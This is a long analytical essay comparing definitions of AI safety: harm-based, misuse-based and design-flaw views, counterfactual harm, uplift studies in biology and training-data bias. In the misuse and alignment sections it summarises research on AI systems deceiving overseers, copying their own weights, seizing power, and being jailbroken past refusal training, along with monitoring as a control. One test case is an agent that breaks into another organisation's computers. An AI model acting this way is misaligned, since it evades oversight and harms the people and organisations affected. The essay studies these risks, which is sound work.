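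An obvious objection is that work on preventing catastrophes would receive less support in the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. The community would still put it first if it reduced expected harm more than other work did, but otherwise giving it priority would make people less safe.

On this view, researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.

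### From priorities to definitions

The Safe Scenario combines a broad definition with a rule for setting priorities, and its argument depends mostly on the rule. The definition covers projects that aim to reduce harm, and the rule ranks them by their expected results. A community that adopted only the definition could still spend its money on whatever was fashionable. The definition would also exclude a project driven by curiosity, even if it greatly reduced harm.

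A broad definition isn't obviously necessary for setting good priorities either. Cancer and heart disease are separate research fields, but a health ministry can still compare what a million pounds would achieve in each. A funder could likewise treat preventing human extinction and preventing unfair lending as separate fields and divide its money between them by expected harm reduction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion also depends on their stated premise that people who fund research or choose experts are guided by the label "AI safety" and neglect what falls outside it. This is plausible for a government that has an AI safety institute and no equivalent for lending. But their thought experiment can't establish this claim about institutions, which evidence on research silos could support or weaken.

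Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that any other way of choosing priorities would probably reduce harm less. This is close to true by definition if the community can estimate how much harm each project will prevent, but usually it can't do so with much confidence. A community with poor estimates might favour harms that are easy to count, and reserving a budget for rare disasters might then prevent more harm than open competition between projects. They could accept such a budget on the grounds that it reduces expected harm. Harm reduction would still be the final aim, but they would be conceding that dividing risks into narrower categories can serve it.

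Some critics want the terminology to reflect those divisions. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wants different names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and he believes people should think about them differently. He is objecting to the single label, and someone who wants to reduce both risks could agree with him.

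Albergotti agrees, and compares AI safety with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that agency also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He also worries that arguments about diversity in generated images will reduce support for work on bioweapon risks.

In *Alignment and safety part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute writes that the Trump administration and technology interests associated "AI safety" with "wokeness" in order to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction. He isn't sure how well this worked, but says it led to some rebranding as "AI security". His account is one insider's impression, but it suggests that a broad label can do political harm, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't weigh.

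Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that foundational work on AI safety had always used a broad definition and that the British institute had tried to narrow it. The former director instead recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately stretched it to cover things like self-driving cars, to make their concern more respectable.

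### Which harms count

People who define safety by harm still have to decide which harms they mean. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli is a safety engineer at the University of York. His definition closely follows the older engineering one, but he interprets several of its words broadly.

"Use" covers the whole setting in which a system operates, including a hospital that relies on it too heavily because of staff shortages. "Caused" covers indirect effects, as when an AI system advises a doctor who makes the final decision, and includes causes as early as data collection. "Harm" ranges from physical accidents to social bias. Judging whether a risk is "unacceptable" involves asking who finds it unacceptable and what they get in return, and Habli wants the people affected, or representatives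 they trust, to help decide.

That last word makes Habli's definition more selective than the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on a trivial harm as AI safety as long as it aims to reduce the harm, whereas Habli considers a system safe already if its risk is small and accepted.

Engineers may not have the tools for so many kinds of harm. Habli and McDermid (2024) asked fellow specialists in safety-critical systems whether they could realistically extend their work to intangible harms. The following January, as part of a larger York team, both men proposed a limit in *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds psychological harm to the physical harms that engineering standards already cover, but leaves out systemic harm, meaning widespread damage to communities or social structures.

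Their case for psychological harm rests partly on social media, which led lawmakers to rethink what online safety means. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also cite studies of harm from AI. In one, campaigners tested three chatbots with prompts about eating disorders, and the chatbots promoted the disorders in response to 23% of the prompts. Another study, of an automated assistant called Dora that telephones patients, warned that if Dora took all the simple consultations, doctors would see only difficult cases and might burn out sooner.

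Fearnley and colleagues count even passing frustration as psychological harm. But a chatbot that frustrates people is unsafe only if a risk assessment finds the risk unacceptable.

They give two reasons for excluding systemic harm. First, harm such as damage to democracy develops slowly and depends on political decisions and cultural changes, so engineers can't find it by testing a model's outputs or estimate it with their usual methods. Second, a discipline responsible for every social value would be overloaded, and its central concept would be vague. They assign the other harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI.

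The practical reason justifies not asking a safety engineer to certify that a chatbot will not damage democracy, but it is a weaker reason for deciding what counts as a safety risk. Human extinction would be physical harm and so belongs on the list, although engineers would find its risk just as hard to estimate. The exclusion also gives odd results for discrimination. Fearnley and colleagues note that people whom faulty systems have denied care or falsely accused of debt have probably suffered psychologically. Many of these cases would then count as safety risks, but because of the distress rather than the lost care or false debt that the victims would mainly complain about.

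### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), two members of the York team, later took a more neutral view of these boundary disputes. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* borrows an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts related to harm tend to expand over time. For example, "bullying" originally meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The term expanded to cover new situations, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, such as acts that happened once or weren't intended.

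Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has expanded beyond its traditional engineering definition in two ways since people began to apply the word to AI. First, it has widened to include systemic injustice and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse. A discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for instance, listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to consider. Second, it has come to include milder psychological effects, such as the anxiety that a social media feed can cause.

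Proponents of a broader concept of risk argue that a team that considers more kinds of harm is more likely to notice how those harms interact. They also argue that the concept can improve safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to specify which harms the argument covers and for whom.

The drawbacks include quarrels over who belongs to the field and the danger that "safety" becomes too vague to guide anyone. Vagueness also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety, a practice known as safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion has been good overall, and ask researchers and policymakers to state which concept they are using.

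How much the concept of AI safety has expanded depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli have good reasons for starting with engineering standards, which many industries already follow. But if the former British research director is right that "AI safety" began as a name for preventing extinction, then the concept included existential risk from the start, and harms such as car crashes were added later.

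### Harm needs a baseline

People who agree on the kinds of harm can still disagree about whether a particular system has harmed anyone, because a harm is a setback relative to some baseline, and they may choose different baselines. Philosophers often use the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off if it had not happened.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, expressed this account mathematically so that AI systems could account for harm. Their first example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated, whereas treatment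 1 kills no one. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but a system that compared only survival rates would rate the two equally.

The same thing can happen when a government automates a benefits scheme. Suppose 1,000 households are eligible for a payment and clerks miss 200 of them. The AI system that replaces the clerks misses 120, including 70 that the clerks had reached.

| | AI reaches | AI misses | Total |
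|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks reached | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Clerks missed | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The new scheme reaches 80 more households than the old one, but it leaves 70 households worse off. Richens and colleagues define the harm to a person as how much better off she would have been under some default action, or zero if she would have been no better off. The benefit is how much better off she is than under the default, or zero if she is no better off. They prove that the expected change in well-being equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If the old scheme is the default and a payment is worth 1 to every household, the new scheme's benefit is 150 and its harm is 70, a difference of 80.

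An official who looks only at the difference assumes that a gained payment cancels a lost one. Richens and colleagues allow a decision-maker to give harm extra weight, but the mathematics doesn't determine the right weight. If a lost payment counts twice as much as a gained one, the AI is still better, by 150 to 140. If it counts three times as much, the weighted harm is 210, which exceeds the benefit of 150, so the clerks should stay. The two schemes break even when a loss counts a little over twice as much as a gain.

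The official may also not know about the 70. The totals of 200 and 120 fit any number of households losing out from zero, if the clerks had also missed all 120, to 120, if the clerks had reached every one. To find the true number, someone has to compare the two lists of households. Even then, the result is right only if the clerks would have kept reaching the same people.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar measure to systems that help human experts make predictions. The measure compares the outcome with what the expert would have done alone. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, observational data can put bounds on the average harm, and its method finds settings that keep this harm below a limit chosen by the user. With a limit of 5%, a benefits scheme that harmed 7% of households would fail, however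 many others it helped.

### Choosing the baseline

The figure of 70 depends on comparing the AI with the clerks. Other comparisons are possible:

| Baseline | Households worse off under the AI | Households better off |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme at all | 0 | 880 |
| The clerks' scheme | 70 | 150 |
| Every eligible household receives its payment | 120 | 0 |

A minister could use the first baseline to claim that the AI has harmed nobody. The 50 households that both schemes missed would probably prefer the third, because the law entitles them to the money even though the clerks had missed them too.

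*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) says, roughly, that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will argue about the default and regard this as a strength of the definition. In one of their examples, a system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues would describe this as a dispute about the right default, which their definition does not settle.

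Beckers and colleagues' definition also handles cases where the victims would have suffered the same outcome anyway. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels nearby were about to kill everyone in it. The bomb seems plainly to have harmed the refugees, but a simple comparison with what would have happened without it suggests that it didn't. Beckers and colleagues use a theory of causation that lets an analyst hold some facts fixed while changing others. If the analyst removes the bomb but holds fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues accept that some complicated cases need a more elaborate measure than their basic one, and offer a version that accounts for how an outcome came about.

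Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent concepts. Lawmakers are unlikely to wait for a replacement. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

The choice of baseline affects what counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception. Suppose a project helps the AI find the 50 households that both schemes missed. If the baseline is that every eligible household receives its payment, the project reduces harm and belongs to AI safety. If the baseline is the clerks' scheme, the project only provides a new benefit and doesn't belong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't specify a baseline, so their definition alone can't settle whether the project counts. They add in a footnote that AI safety research assumes the outcomes it tries to prevent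 are harmful and measurable, and that work challenging these assumptions often lies outside the field, which implies that the field often leaves the question of what counts as harm to others.

### Power, legitimacy and repair

A household might object to the automated scheme for reasons largely unrelated to how many payments it misses. The ministry may have had no authority to let a machine make such decisions, or it may owe the household an explanation, or back payments and an apology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much of the work on these questions outside AI safety, including research on power and legitimacy, on transparency as something valuable in itself, and on accountability, whose main goal they take to be justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They also exclude research on using AI to improve people's lives, for example through new forms of political representation.

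They use these exclusions to answer the charge that the Safety Conception is so broad that it is trivial. A definition has to leave something out, and harm isn't the only thing that matters about AI. They also allow a project to belong to more than one field. A study of how a few companies might use AI to dominate a market could count as AI safety because it aims to prevent harm, while a study of what would entitle anyone to that much power would be political philosophy.

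This is a reasonable account of what the word "safety" means, but it fits less well with their argument about influence. They object to narrower definitions partly because these keep useful experts out of political discussions, yet in the Safe Scenario politicians consult people only to the extent that those people know how to reduce harm. Someone who studied whether the ministry had the right to automate its decisions would then have no claim to speak at a hearing on AI safety, even if the households cared most about legitimacy. Including that person would require giving the hearing a wider title or holding a second hearing.

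### The five cases under a harm-based definition

The Safety Conception covers all five test cases, though the narrower York definition doesn't.

In case A, rural borrowers are refused loans they would have repaid. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include bias and economic harm, so they would count this as a safety risk whether or not the lender intended its model to be fair. But whether the model harms a borrower depends on the baseline, since the borrower may be no worse off than under the old loan officers. Fearnley and colleagues would need evidence that the rejections caused serious distress.

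Case B is simpler under this definition than under the design-flaw definition. An AI-generated picture harmed the classmate in the deepfake, and nobody has to establish what the image generator was for. Habli would add that engineers traditionally treat malicious harm as a security problem and unintended harm as an accident, but his definition covers both.

The weapon in case C causes harm by injuring or killing people, even though it works perfectly. Khlaaf holds that safety engineers must deal with harm like this, which comes from the intention itself. Habli's definition leaves more room for argument, because he accepts that some intended harm is justified, such as a surgeon's incision. A general and a civilian living near the target may well disagree about whether the weapon's risk is acceptable.

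In case D, the workers who lose their jobs are worse off. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would therefore count research on reducing that loss as AI safety, while Fearnley and colleagues would treat the wider disruption as systemic and leave it to ethics. But calling unemployment a safety risk doesn't settle what to do about it. Under the design-flaw definition, a complaint at least goes to whoever can change the system. Here, the institutions best placed to help may be a finance ministry and a training college, which wouldn't normally consider their work AI safety.

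Case E counts if the agent damages the other organisation's computers, steals from it or exposes its customers' data. If the agent breaks in, finds nothing useful and leaves, it may be hard to identify anyone who is worse off. The organisation could say that the agent violated its rights, which is a harm in the broader sense. A researcher trying to stop such break-ins would still be doing AI safety work, because the next one might do damage.

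## Risk as deliberate misuse

Under the misuse-based definition, the main risk to guard against is people using AI to cause harm deliberately. This definition separates a swindler's letters from a bank's careless credit model, because only the swindler wants to hurt someone. A harm-based definition treats both as the same kind of problem.

Researchers who sort risks by intent usually treat misuse as one group among several, but they disagree about what the other groups are and which of them to call "safety".

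### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues describe four areas:

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer. It might give confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong.
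- Mistakes: a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm that the developer didn't intend, and the system didn't know it would. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues divide these risks according to the defences each one needs. If the adversary is a human user, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious activity, restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted customers, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. Refusal training uses the model to help stop the user, but the developer can't count on that help if the adversary is the AI itself. The developer then has to check the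 model's work more closely during training and, in case that fails, limit its access and monitor it, as a company would with an employee who may be disloyal. Mistakes involve no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them.

Misuse is therefore one of their four areas of risk, and they worry most about a form of misalignment in which a powerful AI system deliberately disempowers people to pursue a long-term goal of its own. They also warn that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

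Classifying behaviour by intent is less natural for machines than for people. Shah and colleagues say that a system "knowingly" causes harm if the reason for the harm lies in the model or its training and the designers wouldn't endorse it, even if the system can't state that reason. By this definition, a model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, but a model that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups is misaligned, because the bias is in the model. The definition is a sensible guide to where developers should look for the problem, but it is an odd account of intent, since they name an AI adversary as the key driver of misalignment and few people would call a biased credit model an adversary.

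### From malicious users to dangerous models

The focus on malicious users is older than these four areas. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use as deploying AI, or compromising an AI system, with the aim of undermining the security of another person, organisation or group. Shah and colleagues call their definition of misuse similar, but add the condition that the harm goes against the developer's intent. If a company built a hacking tool and used it against a rival, this would be malicious use under the 2018 definition but not misuse under the later one, because the developer wanted the attack.

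By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy on severe risks from their most advanced models. A developer can't read the minds of its users, but it can test what its model would do for the worst of them. The approach that Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind has four main steps:

1. Researchers describe plausible routes to severe harm, including who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and what the AI would contribute.
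2. They set a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase an attacker's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.
3. They test the model on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. If it does badly, they can argue that it needs no special safeguards.
4. If it does well, they add safeguards and ask a red team, people who play the part of attackers, to get round them. Real attackers may put in much more effort, so the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

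These steps concern harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, but most publicly known misuse is much smaller. Shah and colleagues mention deepfakes that flatter political candidates and scam calls by impersonators. A developer could follow every step and still release an image generator that makes sexual deepfakes, as in case B.

### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while stealing the model or poisoning its training data is a security problem. They contrast this usage with the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which includes malicious use under safety.

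They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the codes match. This catches accidental errors, but Eve, who wants to change the message, can calculate a new checksum for her version. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

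The difference between accidents and attacks also affects how to read test results. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. Ordinary users would rarely see such an answer, but an attacker who found a prompt that worked could reuse it. A failure rate that is tolerable for accidents may therefore be a poor measure of the risk from attacks.

Taken literally, the two definitions leave a gap. Someone who asks an image generator for a sexual deepfake and gets one hasn't attacked the generator's data, algorithms or operations, but the harm isn't unintended either. Lin and colleagues clearly mean to count such cases as security risks, because they list intentional misuse among the security concerns for chatbots. To include them, their definition would have to cover attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI.

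Many incidents involve both safety and security. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car, the takeover is a security breach and the crash that follows is a safety failure. A predictable bias is a safety flaw, but a propagandist can exploit it. Lin and colleagues accept this overlap and want the two disciplines to manage risk together, so their proposal is mostly about which experts and methods to apply to each part of a problem.

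### The case for focusing on intent

Societies already respond to deliberate harm differently from accidents. After a stabbing, the police look for the attacker and don't usually question the company that made the knife. Shah and colleagues point out that laws, police forces and intelligence services prevent deliberate harm partly by intercepting attackers and partly by making attacks unappealing. The threat of prison, which may deter a swindler, doesn't prevent unintended problems such as errors in a dataset.

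Focusing on intent also produces testable claims. A threat model specifies an attacker, a goal and the help the AI would provide, so researchers can check whether the AI provides that help. A general claim that AI will damage society is much harder to test.

The third advantage is that legitimate users can still benefit from what the model knows. The same facts about drug doses can help a nurse and a poisoner. Shah and colleagues want to block the poisoner without blocking the nurse, whereas removing the knowledge from the model would take it away from both.

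Restricting malicious users' access works well only if the developer can tell them apart from ordinary users. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's million users are malicious, and a monitoring system flags 99% of malicious users and 1% of the others. It flags 99 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones. Most ordinary users keep their access, but about 99% of the flagged users have done nothing wrong. Vetting users in advance could reduce these errors, though it would burden students and small clinics that have trouble proving their credentials.

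### Measuring uplift

People committed fraud and broke into computers long before AI, so the total harm from criminals who use AI overstates what AI contributes. Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success that is due to AI, allows a better estimate:

Added harm = attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × severity

The following figures are invented.

| | Break-ins at small firms | Attacks on a national payment system |
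|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Success rate without AI | 2% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with AI | 5% | 0.2% |
| Damage per success | £100,000 | £10 billion |
| Expected added harm per year | £3 million | £100 million |

AI raises the burglars' chance of success by three percentage points and the payment-system saboteurs' by only a tenth of a point. But it adds over thirty times as much harm through the sabotage as through the burglaries, because each successful attack on the payment system does so much damage.

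The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. Shah and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, since AI could enable more people to carry out serious attacks and make attackers harder to catch. If break-in attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,500, expected damage would go from £2 million without AI to £7.5 million with it, so AI would add £5.5 million rather than £3 million. But defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, which could push the attackers' success rate below what it was before AI.

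A developer's safeguards reduce the added harm by denying some attackers the uplift. If they stopped 800 of the original 1,000 burglars from getting useful help, only 200 would gain the extra three points, and the added harm would fall to £600,000.

### What experiments in biology have found

Success rates are the hardest figures to obtain, especially for biological weapons, because researchers can't let people try to make one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five safer tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Nobody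 taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

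Other results favoured the language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with access to a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model combining all five tasks gave an estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling.

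Even a precise ratio wouldn't be enough to calculate the added harm, which also depends on the starting success rate. A ratio of 1.4 adds 20 percentage points to a 50% success rate but only 0.4 points to a 1% rate.

The trial was also too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting the difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the payment-system example would take tens of thousands of participants, so trials like this are unlikely to settle the question for very rare and very destructive attacks.

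The trial also didn't reproduce a real attempt. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, which a malicious novice couldn't expect. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those who had the models never uploaded an image for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because the models dated from mid-2025 and AI has kept improving.

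The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

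One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer an additional explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reanalysed transcripts from the trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. If bad advice held the participants back, the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a newer model. It would take another trial to measure whether better advice leads to more success in the lab.

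Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience was never a strong defence, and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices without language models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult.

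### Whose intention counts

A focus on misuse leaves out accidents, in which nobody wants the harm. It can also leave out harm that somebody foresees and accepts. Aggarwal and colleagues describe debt-collection chatbots that developers trained to maximise repayments, and that sent borrowers threats and shaming messages. The lender presumably wanted the money rather than the distress. If the developer built the chatbot for this purpose and the messages were legal, it would be hard to identify anyone who misused it, however badly the borrowers suffered.

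Harm by developers and governments raises a similar problem. A developer that sets out to cause harm can't commit misuse in Shah and colleagues' sense. Aggarwal and colleagues' database also includes police forces that rapidly introduced facial recognition and used it on protesters. If the supplier designed the system for that, the police are using it as intended. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders and governments as possible adversaries, but mainly as attackers of an AI system, and a government that owns the system doesn't need to attack it.

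Defining misuse by the developer's intent also lets the developer decide what counts as misuse, while the people affected have no say. If a company forbids military use and then permits it the next day, a military customer is no longer misusing the system, even though the customer is doing the same thing as before. Brundage and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by leaving the developer out, but somebody still has to judge whether an action undermines another person's security or merely competes with them, investigates them or defends against them.

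Aggarwal and colleagues' scheme treats intent as just one property of each risk. A scheme like this can show which harms are deliberate without excluding the rest.

### When an obedient system helps the wrong person

Defences against misuse and misalignment can also interfere with each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task. If an AGI's goals differ from ours, it might try to seize power, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. The usual remedy is alignment, which means making the system try to do what its designers or users want. But some of those people may want terrible things. A would-be dictator could use a system strong enough to dominate humanity, but only if he could rely on it to follow his instructions, and alignment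 would make that more likely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this is a trade-off whose size depends on the circumstances, rather than a dilemma. One reason is that a system can be aligned with different groups. If it served everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside the group for it to sacrifice. Alignment also comes in degrees, so there may be a level that prevents a takeover by the AI without making it a reliable weapon. Finally, a system might share its operators' present goals without adopting new ones when they change their minds. That would make it harder to use for a long, complicated plot, though it might also escape their control.

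They think many current techniques probably create this trade-off in practice. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model a better source of dangerous information. Harmlessness counteracts this, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try such prompts. People with the weights can retrain the model, and so can the company's own staff, perhaps under pressure from a government.

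One objection is that training a model to refuse harmful requests is itself a form of alignment, and it reduces misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model without the training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous. That comparison is fair for judging alignment as a whole, but if a developer already has a helpful model, adding refusal training should still make misuse harder. Their argument is therefore strongest against techniques that make a system easier for anyone to control.

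The paper acknowledges that its argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. It also identifies measures that could reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, such as slowing competitive races between developers and having outsiders assess models before release. A developer that worried about only one of these risks could easily overlook how its work on that risk affects the other.

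### Intent in the five cases

The table shows how a simple test of deliberate misuse compares with the two schemes that sort risks by intent.

| Case | Deliberate misuse? | Shah and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: credit model rejects rural borrowers | No | Misalignment, if the designers wouldn't endorse the bias | Safety |
| B: user makes a sexual deepfake | Yes | Misuse, if the developer opposes such images | Security, judging by their examples |
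| C: weapon hits the target it was ordered to hit | Disputed | Misuse only if the developer opposed such a strike | Neither: the harm is intended and nobody attacked the system |
| D: automation eliminates jobs | No | Structural risk | Safety, if foreseen job losses count as unintended |
| E: agent breaks into another organisation's computers | No | Misalignment, or a mistake if it lacked vital information | Safety |

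Case B fits the misuse-based definition best because the user chose to make the picture. But he might say it was a joke and he never meant to hurt his classmate. The definition would then cover the case only if intending to make the picture is enough, regardless of how he expected her to feel.

In case C, the operators aim to undermine somebody's security, so Brundage and colleagues' wording would cover even a lawful strike against an invading army. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether the strike counts as misuse would depend on what the manufacturer wanted. Neither definition depends on whether the attack was justified, which is what most people would argue about.

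The companies in case D know that jobs will disappear, but they want lower costs and would be just as happy if every worker found a better job. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use job losses as an example of a risk that doesn't fit the common division between accidents and misuse.

In case E, the user asked for something harmless, so nobody misused the system. If a criminal had ordered the same break-in, it would be misuse, but the organisation's security staff might see the same activity on their network either way. They would have to shut the intruder out before they could find out what anyone had intended.

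## Can a new version remove the risk? The case of skewed training data

The design-flaw definition is most useful when somebody can fix the flaw. Aggarwal and colleagues call bias from skewed training data a "quintessential" AI safety risk. It passes their remediability heuristic because more representative data could conceivably reduce it.

How well collecting more representative data works depends on why the output is biased. The cause may be an unrepresentative sample, a badly chosen target, records of past discrimination or a real difference between groups. All four could affect one lender's model, and more representative data directly addresses only the first.

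### Four sources of biased output

The credit model in case A learned from a sample that left out farmers, so it had no examples of people who earn nothing for five months and still repay after the harvest. Training it on records of farmers' loans would teach it this pattern, but those records may be hard to get because a lender can only observe repayment by people it has lent to.

A model's target is what it learns to predict. Suppose a lender wants to know who can afford a loan but trains its model to predict monthly spending, because spending is easy to measure. The model will underrate frugal households. More data will make its spending predictions more accurate, but it will keep underrating frugal households until someone chooses a different target.

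A model trained on past decisions can learn the discrimination in them. One entry in Aggarwal and colleagues' database describes credit models that learned from applicants' names and repeated a past pattern of rejecting Muslims. The training data treats unfair rejections as correct answers, so ten times as many records would only help the model copy the old loan officers more exactly. Deleting the names may not be enough. Another entry describes models that use neighbourhood data and reproduce old gaps in lending to districts where minorities live. Repayment records would be a better guide than approval records, but they leave out the people whom the officers turned away.

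Finally, base rates, meaning how common something is in each group, may really differ. If one group defaults on loans more often, that difference will appear even in a perfectly representative sample. It may have unjust causes, such as generations without access to cheap credit, but the data aren't wrong, so retraining can't correct them.

### Faces

The best evidence that new versions can reduce bias comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

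Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women that were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Large improvements were possible, but they seem to have come mainly at companies whose failures had been published. The re-audit is evidence that a new version can reduce this kind of bias. It is weaker evidence that better data was the reason, because outsiders couldn't see what the companies had changed.

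Recent British tests of face recognition, which identifies people rather than guessing their gender, have had mixed results. Police forces compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested how often the search software produces a match for someone who isn't in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the large gap appeared when the testers used a lower accuracy setting.

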